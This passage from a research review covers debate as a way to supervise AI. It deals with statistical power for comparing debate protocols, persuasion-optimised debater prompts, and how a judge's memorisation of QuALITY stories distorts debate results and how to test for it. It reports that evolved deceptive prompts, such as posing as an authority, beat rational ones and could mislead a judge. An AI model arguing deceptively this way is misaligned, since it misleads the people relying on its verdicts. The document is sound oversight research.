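Debates over a hidden passage also reveal little about whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability. Judges make different mistakes when nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues examined twelve logic puzzles on which their strongest judge chose the wrong side, and traced eleven to the judge's own errors in logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge had failed to act on it. On QuALITY, where the passage is hidden, Khan and colleagues found invalid logic by the judge in only 2% of the debates that human judges got wrong.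 The comparison is loose because Kenton's judge was a language model and Khan's were people. It still suggests that QuALITY mostly tests whether debaters bring out the right evidence, while tasks with nothing hidden test whether the judge can use the arguments it is given.

Every available substitute for a superhuman system has a weakness of this kind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* acknowledges this about its own design, in which the debater is a model with higher benchmark scores than the judge. Hiding the passage from the judge is still a reasonable way to study how well debate works when the judge can see only a little of the evidence. The results should carry much less weight as evidence that people could supervise mathematics, code or scientific arguments they do not understand.

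### How many judgements a comparison needs

Scores near the maximum make methods harder to compare. Suppose two methods have true accuracies p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about this many independent judgements for each method:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection (power). The table applies the formula to the main results of Khan and colleagues and to two invented comparisons nearer the ceiling.

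| Comparison | Accuracies | Judgements per method |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and consultancy, language-model judges | 76% and 54% | 70 |
| Debate and consultancy, human judges | 88% and 78% | 220 |
| Two strong methods | 95% and 90% | 430 |
| Two very strong methods | 95% and 93% | 2,200 |

Methods that score near the maximum can differ only slightly, and detecting a small difference takes many more questions. Shrinking the difference from 22 points to 2 multiplies the required number of questions by 121. High scores by themselves reduce that number by a factor of almost four, because they vary less from sample to sample.

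Khan and colleagues used one set of 400 questions and another of 291 for their language-model judges, several times what they needed to separate 76% from 54%. But with 400 judgements per method, a method would have to score about 97% to be reliably distinguished from one at 93%. QuALITY probably does not contain enough suitable questions to detect much smaller differences. Of the 4,609 questions with published answers, about half are HARD and about three-quarters concern Gutenberg stories. Roughly 1,700 meet both conditions, and the stricter filter that Khan and colleagues applied would leave fewer.

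Asking more judges about the same questions helps only partly, because judges tend to fail on the same ones. The 953 human judgements in the final test covered 47 questions. People also remember what they have read, so the researchers could use only one question per story with human judges, which left 200 questions for all their human experiments.

Testing both methods on the same questions reduces the number needed, because the comparison then depends only on the questions where their verdicts differ. Suppose only debate is right on 3% of all questions, and only a rival method is right on 1%. Detecting that two-point advantage takes about 780 shared questions, instead of 2,200 for each method. If debate had the same advantage but got right every question that the rival did, about 390 would be enough. The 400 questions used by Khan and colleagues would therefore suffice only in this most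 favourable case.

These limits matter less for comparing debate with consultancy. Better consultants lower the judge's accuracy when they defend wrong answers, so the gap between debate and consultancy should stay wide even with far stronger models. The limits matter most for choosing between two good versions of debate. Human judges had already reached 88% accuracy in 2024, and more with pooled votes, which leaves very little room to show that a new protocol is better.

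### Differences between debaters who all read well

Choosing evidence for someone who has not read the story is evidently a separate skill from answering questions about it, so a debate experiment can still measure that skill after question-answering scores have levelled off. GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer 92.5% of the time when it had the story. When two copies of it debated and human judges picked the wrong answer, Khan and colleagues found that the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of cases. It often left out a passage that proved its answer or refuted its opponent, and it sometimes repeated a quotation from an earlier round.

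Rebuttal is harder to measure on QuALITY. In 26% of those mistaken debates, the correct debater had not answered the opponent's points adequately, so better rebuttals might have helped. But language-model judges in the same study did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. They inferred that exposing an opponent's errors, which is central to the case for debate, may bring no advantage on this benchmark. By contrast, Michael and colleagues attributed a third of the judges' mistakes in the human debates to ending a debate before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

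Persuasiveness can also vary while reading ability stays the same. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) gave copies of one model different prompts on how to argue. The first 35 prompts were short and fell into seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts competed in debates about QuALITY-HARD stories. The judge came from the same model family as the debaters and could not see the story. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the weaker half of each prompt family and had a language model write new variants of the survivors. As a control, they kept the worst prompts instead in one family of deliberately inept strategies. They ran the process for 20 generations with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes.

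Instructions alone made a large difference. Excluding the inept family, the evolved prompts had an average Elo rating (a measure of skill borrowed from chess) 132 points higher than prompts the model had written without competition, which corresponds to winning about 68% of debates. The same model was reading the same stories, so none of this advantage can come from better reading.

More persuasive strategies also tended to make the judge more accurate on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 in the run that Reedi and colleagues highlight. That run used the smallest model and only ten questions. It also included the inept strategies, which probably strengthened the correlation because they score low on both measures. In another run, with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations before deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. By then the deceptive prompts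 told the debater to pose as a leading authority and stress expert agreement, which is poorly suited to discussing a short story.

Reedi and colleagues' design probably gave debaters more room to deceive than Khan and colleagues' did. Their published prompts contain no system for verifying quotations, so the judge had no way to recognise an invented detail. They also used the next wrong option in QuALITY's list instead of the best distractor, and this would often have made the wrong side harder to defend honestly.

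The main comparison is between strategies evolved to win and strategies evolved in pairs to help the judge find the correct answer. In ten of twelve combinations of model size and question count, the strategies evolved to win had a smaller gap between accuracy on the questions used to evolve them and accuracy on new ones. Their largest advantage, 13.9 points, came with the smallest model and three questions. With 100 questions, their advantage was 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but the truth-seeking pairs had a 1.6-point advantage for the middle-sized model.

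## Have models already seen the stories, the questions and the answers?

Every experiment that hides a story from the judge depends on the judge not having learned it already. That is doubtful when the judge is a language model trained on much of the public internet. QuALITY's stories were online long before the benchmark existed, and the answers to more than two-thirds of its questions are public. It is harder to tell how much of this material models have retained.

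### Four kinds of exposure

A model may have trained on a passage, on summaries or discussion of it, on a question about it, or on the question together with its answer. These kinds of exposure would help a judge in different ways.

A model that remembered the whole passage could answer as if it had the text, and could notice when a debater misrepresented the plot. A model that had seen only summaries and discussion would know the outline of the story, which would be enough for questions about the main events but perhaps not for questions about a minor character's motives. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) reports this kind of knowledge in current models. Given only a film's title and year, Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 answered 39% to 41% of questions about it correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. The researchers attribute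 this to online discussion of the films, although hints in the wording of the options could explain some of the difference. They had to discard 151 of their 779 questions to bring the models' scores down to chance.

Seeing a question without its answer helps a model much less. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leak that gives a signal about a correct answer, so it excludes questions without answers and, generally, passages. This definition suits an ordinary reading test, in which the model receives the passage anyway. In a debate experiment, the judge is not supposed to have the passage, so earlier exposure to it matters even if no answer has leaked.

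A model that has seen a question and its answer in training may not remember them, but if it does, it can answer without the story. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, extra training on test questions and answers, then fine-tuned it on separate training questions. It often did no better than a version that had seen similar questions from outside the test set. Only fine-tuning directly on the test answers gave a clear advantage. Larger models memorise more, so this result probably understates the risk for current ones.

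### How QuALITY could have reached the training data

The permissive licences on QuALITY's texts also make them attractive as training data. The *Slate* articles come from the Open American National Corpus, a public collection of American English. The other non-fiction comes from an online magazine, a website and a book about open access. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts were too long for the benchmark, so Pang and colleagues cut them at around 6,000 words. A model trained on the full version of a story may therefore know an ending that the debaters do not.

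The questions are nearly as exposed as the stories. Answers are public for the 2,523 questions in the training set and the 2,086 in the development set. Khan and colleagues drew on these two sets, so withholding the test answers protects the leaderboard but not their debate results. Developers are also allowed to fine-tune a model on the training set, which exists for that purpose, and that model could later serve as a judge on questions whose answers it has already learned.

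Copies of QuALITY material have also spread to other datasets. Pang and colleagues arranged for QuALITY to be part of SCROLLS, a collection of long-text tasks, and both ZeroSCROLLS and *L-Eval* reuse some of its questions. A related dataset, sQuALITY, adds summaries written by people. Published debate transcripts are another possible source of contamination, because a transcript puts a question next to the most useful quotations from the story, and the accompanying results may identify the correct answer.

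The largest known source of discussion about these stories is text written by a language model. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model the contents of a small collection of texts. They took the 265 texts in QuALITY's training and development sets and had GPT-4 Turbo write about how the people, places and ideas in each text relate to one another. The output, which they put online, is 455 million tokens long, about 350 times the length of the originals. It would make up 0.003% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the scale that Yang and colleagues give for leading open models. There is no public evidence on whether any commercial developer has included it in training data.

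### What models remember of books

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested GPT-4's memory of 571 works of fiction. From each book they took 100 short passages, each containing exactly one name, removed the name and asked the model to fill it in. The passages contain almost no clues to the missing name. One of the researchers tried the task and got every answer wrong, and always answering "Mary" would score 0.6%. GPT-4 supplied the right name 98% of the time for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% for the first *Harry Potter* book and 57% for *1984*.

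GPT-4 averaged 24% on novels published before 1923 and 24% on science fiction and fantasy, but no more than about 5% on any other category. The best-known science fiction and fantasy titles in the sample were books such as *Dune* and *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-4 also did better on books whose text appeared more often in web searches, with a rank correlation between its score and the number of Google results of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both the number of copies online and the memorisation. If they are right, GPT-4 is less likely to have memorised the forgotten magazine stories among QuALITY's many science fiction texts than these famous novels.

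A model can train on a book and retain almost none of its wording. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a continuation as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

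For most books, less than 2% of the text passed this test in either Llama 1 65B or Llama 3.1 70B, but for some the share was far higher. With the threshold raised to 1%, Cooper and colleagues could extract 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Both books were in the model's training data. The older Llama 1 65B had memorised far less of *Harry Potter* (25%) but only slightly less of *Sandman Slim* (0.3%).

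Commercial models show similar variation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their 13 books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, but most attempts on the copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less.

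Evidence on shorter fiction is limited. *StoryScope* (2026) compared model-written stories with related human ones and flagged 0.7% of 50,672 comparisons for suspicious overlap. A low rate is unsurprising because the models were writing new stories rather than reproducing old ones. The strongest cases involved much-reprinted works such as *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *The Call of Cthulhu*, which agrees with the book studies.

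Findings about how much exact wording models memorize from famous novels therefore carry over poorly to obscure magazine stories. In this respect, most of QuALITY's stories are probably closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter*. But a judge can answer a question about why a character lied without remembering the exact wording, and extraction tests do not measure this looser knowledge of a story.

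### Answering QuALITY questions without the story

A closed-book test measures prior exposure more directly, by asking a model the questions without giving it the text. Yang and colleagues ran one on QuALITY because they needed texts that existing models knew poorly. They used all 4,609 questions with public answers and included the story's title and author in each prompt to identify the text. GPT-4 answered 51.3% correctly without the story and 86.1% with it. GPT-3.5's scores were 44.8% and 72.6%. Yang and colleagues concluded from the large improvement that the texts were obscure enough for their purpose.

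A score of 51.3% is less reassuring for a debate experiment, which depends on the judge's ignorance. The score is easier to interpret when corrected for chance, as in the SAT-style score in the Metaculus questions. If a model answers every question, its corrected score is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. GPT-4 gets 0.35 without the story and 0.81 with it, so it achieves about 43% of its full score without reading the story.

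Later experiments measured how much deliberate training on the stories can raise a model's score. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 455 million tokens of explanations, discussions and other retellings of the QuALITY texts. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used up to 700 million tokens of retellings and question-and-answer pairs. A language model wrote the pairs from the stories, so they were not the benchmark's own questions.

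| Model, without the story | Extra training | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% | 0.19 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | Training questions from QuALITY and another reading test | 43.3% | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 44.8% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B (Yang and colleagues) | Retellings | 56.2% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B (Tang and colleagues) | Retellings | 57.0% | 0.43 |
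| Llama 3.1 8B (Han and colleagues) | Retellings and question-and-answer pairs | 68.2% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B (Han and colleagues) | Retellings and question-and-answer pairs | 70.1% | 0.60 |

"None" means that the researchers added no training of their own. What the developers had already included is unknown.

After this training, the two small models that Han and colleagues used did slightly better from memory than the original versions did with a search system that fetched excerpts from the stories. They also found that larger models learn from less text. They estimate that to match the search system, a model with 14 billion parameters needs retellings totaling about 100 times the length of the original texts, while one with 1.7 billion needs about 800 times.

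Training on the stories themselves was much less effective. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on the original passages alone, its closed-book score fell. They suggest that a model learns little from seeing a fact in only one form, and that heavy training on such a small collection may also have harmed the model's general command of English. If the same holds for large models, summaries and retellings may be a bigger threat to a debate experiment than the stories on Project Gutenberg.

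GPT-4's score of 0.35 does not mean that it remembered the answers to 35% of the questions. DeBERTaV3-large reached its 43.3%, on the separate test questions, from the wording alone. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with accuracy *g*. Its overall accuracy *a* is then k + (1 − k)g, which gives:

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

GPT-4 would have known 35% of the answers if *g* were 25%, but 14% if *g* were 43.3%. At the higher value, GPT-3.5 would have known only 3%. The true value of *g* for GPT-4 is unknown. GPT-4 presumably had less training on questions of this type than DeBERTaV3-large, but it was far more capable and may have been better at spotting implausible options.

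The debate experiments support the lower estimates. A judge who knew 35% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 68% on two-option questions, and one who knew 14% would score 57%. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges scored only 48% without the story, on questions with few implausible options to rule out. Most of GPT-4's closed-book advantage therefore probably came from good guessing, although the title and author may also have helped it remember.

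Repeating the closed-book test without the title and author would help to show whether a model is guessing well or relying on memory. Its accuracy should drop only a little if it is guessing, and more if it is relying on memory. Han and colleagues found a similar effect in training. Accuracy fell when the retellings left out details such as the story's title and author, apparently because the model could not connect what it had learned to the right text.

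### Testing a model for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the benchmark, which developers usually do by looking for shared sequences of words. OpenAI flagged a test item for GPT-3 if it shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, while Google flagged an item for PaLM if 70% of the item's eight-word sequences appeared there. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, notes that OpenAI's rule flagged over 90% of the examples in three reading benchmarks. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned anything from it. The search also misses paraphrases, so it could overlook most of the 455 million tokens of retellings. For nearly all leading models, outside researchers can't run the search because they don't have the training data.

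Li proposed a test that does not need the training data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and an unusually low value suggests that the model has seen the text before. Li used the logarithmic form:

P = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *q* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, *P* would be 1. *P* alone can't show whether the model has seen a text, because simple prose is easy to predict either way. Li therefore compared each benchmark with similar texts that the model had probably trained on and similar texts written after the model's release. For three reading benchmarks based on Wikipedia, GPT-3 and three Llama models gave values suggesting substantial memorisation. Li tested only the passages, because there were no suitable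 new questions and answers for comparison.

This method would be awkward to apply to QuALITY. A story written after a model's release could only imitate 1950s magazine fiction, and the imitation might be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory. Undigitised stories from the same period would make a better comparison. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

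The name-filling test can be run with only a chat window, and a high score is good evidence that a model knows the text. But Chang and colleagues excluded any book with fewer than 100 suitable passages of 40 to 60 tokens. An average QuALITY text contains only about 100 passages of that length, and few of them will include exactly one name, as the test requires. Researchers would have to combine many stories, which would give a score for the collection but not for any one story. Palavalli and colleagues add that nobody knows how well the test detects exposure to summaries.

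Asking a model to summarise a story from its title and author would fill that gap. Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then had GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims and check them against the text. They used the test to compare training methods, but it could also show which plots a judge already knows.

The strongest evidence that a model has seen a QuALITY story is that it can continue the story word for word. A model that can do this has almost certainly trained on the story. Cooper and colleagues checked their version of this test on four books published after the Llama models had finished training, and no passages except copyright notices and popular quotations came close to their threshold.

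A model's failure to continue the text is much weaker evidence that it hasn't seen the text than success is that it has. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, yet the test detects almost no memorization of it. A test that requires an exact match can also miss passages that a model remembers with small variations. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had essentially no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with a few small changes.

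Other tests check whether a model has seen the questions rather than the stories. In the Data Contamination Quiz, which Palavalli and colleagues describe, a model has to pick a benchmark's original wording from several close paraphrases. A model that reliably picks the original has probably seen it. Like perplexity, name-filling and continuation, this test can only detect what a model has retained, and a model can train on a text but retain too little for any of these tests to detect. So while the training data are secret, no combination of negative results can prove that a model never saw QuALITY.

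Researchers trained some small models on retellings of the stories, so exposure is documented for those models. Large commercial models have very likely trained on the passages, which have long been freely available, and Michael and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had. These models have likely also trained on the public questions and answers, because so many copies exist. However, there seem to be no published measurements of this for any leading model, and no closed-book QuALITY score for one newer than GPT-4. The 2024 scores are a poor guide to how well a current judge would answer without the passage, since newer models may also have trained on later copies and retellings.

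## How does memorisation distort a debate result, and which checks catch it?

Memorisation distorts a debate result mainly through the judge, because the debaters already have the full text. Debate looks less useful than it is if the judge can recall the answer before the debate starts, and more useful than it is if the judge recalls the answer only after reading the debaters' quotations.

### Debaters who remember the answers

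In most debate experiments the researchers assign the answers, so a debater cannot win by remembering which one is correct. But a debater defending the wrong answer might concede more often if it remembered the right one, and Khan and colleagues warn that concessions inflate the judge's accuracy. A debater might also have learned the longer version of a story that Pang and colleagues cut short. It could then quote events from after the cut, though the program that checks quotations would mark those lines as unverified.

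In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) tested a debater that had trained on the answers. They wanted to get more use out of old benchmarks, not to supervise AI systems. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection, and removed the incorrect answer choices. They gave one model, Pro, the official answer to defend. They told the other, Con, that this answer was wrong, and Con had to propose and defend an alternative. GPT-4o, judging without the official answer, read two to five rounds and decided which side had the stronger case. If neither side had clearly won after five rounds, Pro won by default.

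Cao and Zhao then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same 50 questions. Its accuracy in ordinary testing rose from 50% to 82%, but it did no better in debate.

| Debater | Opponent | Wins as Pro | Wins as Con | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 | 26% | 6% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | Original Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 44% | 46% |

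Cao and Zhao conclude that the fine-tuned model had memorised answers without understanding them, and that debate exposes this. The evidence that the model got worse at debating is weak. With 50 debates in each role, the fall from 12% to 6% is a fall from six wins to three, and one of two equal debaters could easily win only 46 of 100 debates by chance. The results do support the claim that 32 points of extra accuracy gave the model no visible advantage in debate.

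The debate format explains much of that. Pro is given the official answer, so remembering it doesn't help, and Con has to argue against it, so remembering it may even hurt. Training on 50 exam questions could also have made the model worse at writing arguments. The experiment is good evidence that memorised answers don't help a debater much, but weaker evidence that debate measures understanding.

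The fine-tuned model also served as one of seven judges in a tournament between four other models, and it ranked them in the same order as the original Llama did. Each judge decided 600 debates in which every debater argued both sides equally often, so a judge that always voted for the official answer would have given each debater 150 wins. The fine-tuned judge gave the debaters between 117 and 169 wins, a slightly wider range than the original's 127 to 167, so it was evidently not voting from memory. But Cao and Zhao's prompt told judges that they only needed to decide who had argued better, not which answer was correct. The result may not hold for QuALITY debates, where the judge has to pick the correct answer and remembering it would help.

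### A worked example of a judge who remembers

Suppose a judge remembers the correct answer to 30% of a set of two-option questions and knows nothing about the rest. On the rest, it is right 50% of the time by guessing and 75% of the time after a debate. If *r* is the share it remembers and *d* is its accuracy after a debate on the others, then:

no-passage accuracy = r + (1 − r) × 0.5

debate accuracy = r + (1 − r) × d

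The table compares this judge with one who remembers nothing, and with one who remembers the same 30% only when quotations in the transcript remind them. All three judges are 100% accurate when they have the passage.

| | No memory | Memory available at any time | Memory only when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-passage accuracy | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Debate accuracy | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Gain from debate | 25 points | 17.5 points | 32.5 points |
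| Gap recovered | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

If the judge can use its memory at any time, the gain from debate shrinks by 30%, because debate can help only with the questions the judge doesn't remember. The room for improvement also shrinks by 30%, so the gap recovered stays at 0.50. The gap recovered is therefore a better measure than the raw gain when researchers suspect contamination. However, it does change if with-passage accuracy is below 100% and memory does not raise it. If that accuracy stayed at 92.5%, for example, the gap recovered would rise from 0.59 to 0.64.

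Prompted memory is more troublesome because it leaves the no-passage score at 50%, as if the judge had memorised nothing. Both measures then overstate the effect of debate, because they include answers the judge had already memorised. A debate score well below 100% doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that the judge has not memorised every answer.

Memorisation can also raise or lower debate's measured advantage over consultancy. Suppose that, on questions it doesn't remember, the judge is right 75% of the time after a debate and 60% after a consultancy, a true advantage of 15 points. If the judge remembers 30% of the answers under both procedures, the measured advantage falls to 10.5 points. But a consultant defending a wrong answer tends to leave out the most revealing passages, which may be the ones most likely to prompt a memory. If the judge remembers 30% of the answers under debate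 and only 10% under consultancy, the measured advantage rises to 18.5 points.

These numbers are only illustrative. Real judges will remember some stories vaguely or wrongly, and a persuasive debater may talk a judge out of a correct memory. Another assumption in the model is that the judge is equally likely to remember questions the debate would have settled anyway and questions it would not. If judges mostly remember questions that the quotations already answer, memory adds less to the debate score.

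### Can a debate prompt a judge's memory?

There seems to be no published test of prompted recall inside a debate. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on ordinary question answering.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that all 16 models tested answered more accurately when given the first token of the correct answer, on three English question sets and in seven other languages. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 90.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90.9% to 95.4% for the 70B version. Models can evidently produce some memorised answers that the question alone doesn't bring out. But the start of the answer is a much stronger hint than a quotation from a story, and these figures include questions with one-token answers, which the cue reveals in full.

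An example from Yang and colleagues is closer to a debate because it involves a QuALITY text. After training Llama 3 8B on retellings of the texts, they asked it how dentistry in the United States had changed. The question named neither a title nor an author, but the subject was enough of a cue for the model to draw on a *Slate* article about dentists. A debate transcript also contains character names and quotations, which give a judge far more to recognise.

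Yang and colleagues also measured how much memory adds when a model can read relevant excerpts. They tested the original and the trained model with and without excerpts found by a search system, which gives the four scores below.

| | No excerpts | With excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Trained on retellings | 56.2% | 62.6% |

The training added 16.7 points without excerpts but only 2.2 with them. By the earlier formula for separating knowing from guessing, the trained model had learned about 28% of the answers that the original did not know, close to the 30% in the worked example. If it had learned the same share of the answers that the excerpts failed to settle, memory would have added about 11 points with excerpts. Apparently, most of what the model remembered was information it could also get from the excerpts.

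This is some reason to think the worked example exaggerates the harm, but it is far from conclusive, because the search system was meant to help and nobody was arguing for a wrong answer. The training may also have made the model slightly worse at reading, which would hide part of the benefit of memory. A much larger model might combine memory and reading better.

### What a no-passage score can rule out

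The standard check for memorisation is to test the model without the passage. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges scored 48% this way, which is good evidence that they had not simply memorised the answer key.

The score appears to come from the 47 questions that Khan and colleagues also gave to human judges, and with so few questions the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 62%. A judge who knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 62%. This range excludes the higher of the previous section's two estimates for GPT-4 (35% of answers known) but not the lower one (14%). A score of 48% on a set of 400 questions, which Khan and colleagues also used, would limit the share of answers known to about 6%.

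Even that calculation assumes that a judge that had memorised nothing would score 50%. Khan and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong answer for each question and kept only questions that most hurried readers got wrong, so a judge relying on plausibility alone might do worse than chance. If it would score 40% without memorisation, a score of 48% would mean that it had memorised about 13% of the answers.

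A more basic problem is that the judge may know a story but not recognise that the question is about it. One QuALITY question asks, "What is Russell's greatest fear?" A model that had read thousands of stories would have little chance of identifying the right Russell from this and four short options. Yang and colleagues added the title and author to every question for this reason. The quotations in a debate might identify the story just as well. The judges of 2024 may therefore have memorised some of the stories, even though their score of 48% shows that they could not answer from the question alone. The score is also not evidence about newer models.

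A high no-passage score is just as hard to interpret, because the wording of the options can give the answer away. The human judges' 60% more likely reflects such hints, or luck on a small batch of questions, than memory. The best model of 2021 scored 43.3% from the questions and options alone and still scored 38.2% on QuALITY-HARD, where chance was 25%, so the speed check removed some of the hints but not all. Pang and colleagues had kept the question writers for the training and test sets mostly separate, so the model was not just picking up one writer's habits.

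The choice of wrong option also affects no-passage scores. Kenton and colleagues paired each correct answer with a random wrong option instead of the most tempting one, which probably makes guessing easier. They also note that the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, one of their tasks, may not require the article. No-passage scores from different studies are therefore not comparable as measures of contamination.

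Human judges who have never read the stories can provide a rough baseline for guessing. If they scored 60% and a model scored 70% on the same questions, the model might remember a quarter of the answers that the judges could not guess. It might also be better than people at spotting implausible options.

### Checks that separate memory from debate

Researchers can drop every question that the judge answers correctly without the story. This filter is easy to run, but it also removes half of the questions the judge has not memorised, because a judge who knows nothing still guesses correctly half the time when there are two options. In the worked example, only 35% of the questions would remain.

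The surviving questions are also unusual because the judge leans towards the wrong answer on all of them. If the judge answers the same way again, its no-passage accuracy on them is 0%. Using 0% as the baseline would overstate the benefit of debate. A debate accuracy of 75% would give a gap recovered of 0.75, instead of the 0.50 it would give with a 50% baseline.

A less strict filter would test the judge on each question twice, with the options in both orders, and drop the question only if the judge is right both times. Language models often choose by position when they have no better basis, so an answer that changes with the order is unlikely to come from memory. The judge's stated confidence would be a poor substitute for this test, because Khan and colleagues found many cases in which GPT-4-Turbo was over 98% confident in a choice but reversed it when they swapped the options. Neither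 filter catches an answer that the judge remembers only after seeing a quotation.

#### Quotations without arguments

Testing the judge on the quotations without the arguments partly controls for memorisation. The quotations can prompt the same memories with or without the arguments, so the difference between this score and the debate score is mostly free of prompted recall and shows what the arguments added. In Khan and colleagues' experiment the arguments added nothing, since the judge did best with quotations alone. The comparison cannot show whether the high debate score came from evidence in the quotations or from memories they prompted.

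The researchers could separate them better by showing the judge quotations that identify the story but don't help answer the question, such as its opening lines. A judge with no memory of the story should gain nothing from these quotations. If a judge's score rises from 50% without the story to 65% with them, the judge is probably remembering the story. *OWL* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model for the title and author of a passage, which researchers could use to check whether the chosen lines are enough to identify the story.

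This check takes moderate effort, because someone who knows the story has to make sure the lines contain no clue to the answer. It would not detect a judge who remembers a detail only when they see the passage that contains it.

#### Changed names and reversed facts

Researchers can also change the characters' names to block word-for-word recall while keeping the plot. *Beyond Math* (2024) describes several ways to do this. One replaces each name with a placeholder such as P0 or P1. Another substitutes names from the same culture, so that Sheldon and Amy become Andrew and Sally, and a third uses names from a different culture.

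A program can quickly change the names in a story, provided it makes the same changes in the question and the options. In a debate, the changed names would also reveal a debater that relies on memory, because a quotation with the original name would no longer match the text.

A judge may still recognise the plot after the names are replaced, and the new names can bring associations of their own. In a name-filling test by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4's wrong answers were about 1.4 times as likely to be characters from books it had memorised as characters from books it had not. Replacement names should therefore not come from famous books.

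Reversing a fact is a stronger test, because it makes the remembered answer wrong. The correct answer to the question about Russell is that he fears being lost and alone. Researchers could rewrite the story so that he fears losing his mind, and change the correct answer to match. A judge that relied on the debate would do as well as before, while one that relied on memory would be wrong. The next table adds this test and the irrelevant quotations to the worked example, assuming that the judge always trusts its memory.

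| | No memory | Memory available at any time | Memory only when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Irrelevant quotations | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Debate, original story | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Debate, reversed facts | 75% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The difference between the last two rows is 30 points for both judges who remember, which is exactly the share of answers they remember:

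[r + (1 − r) × d] − (1 − r) × d = r

This works even if the judge needs prompting to recall an answer, and researchers do not need to know how often it guesses correctly. If the judge sometimes follows the debaters' arguments rather than its own memory, the difference will be smaller than the share of questions it remembers. The difference is arguably more useful than that share, because it measures how much memory changed the verdicts.

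Editing the story takes the most work. A story of 5,000 words may support one fact in a dozen places, and if the editor missed a single sentence, the debater defending the wrong answer could quote it as real evidence. New readers would then have to check the answers. Pang and colleagues paid readers an average of $14.63 to read a passage and answer all its questions, so three to five readers would cost roughly $44 to $73 per story.

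Many questions also have no simple fact to reverse. In Pang and colleagues' sample of 500 questions, at most about 15% concerned a person, place, number, object or similar detail. Far more asked for a description, a reason or an interpretation, and changing one of those could require rewriting much of the plot. The test would then cover the questions that are easiest to edit, which may not be the ones judges remember best.

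#### Judges with known training data

The remaining approach is to control what the judge has learned. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes methods that reword or reorder a test's questions from controlled experiments that deliberately add test material to the training data. Singh's experiment with private answers, described in the first section, was a controlled experiment. For debate, researchers would train one copy of a judge on the stories, leave another copy without that training, and give both the same transcripts. Any difference in accuracy would come from the extra training, including anything the trained judge remembered because of the quotations.

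A suitable pair of models already exists. Yang and colleagues published their trained version of Llama 3 8B, which is 16.7 points more accurate than the original when neither sees the stories. Running both as judges on a few hundred existing transcripts would directly test prompted recall and cost very little.

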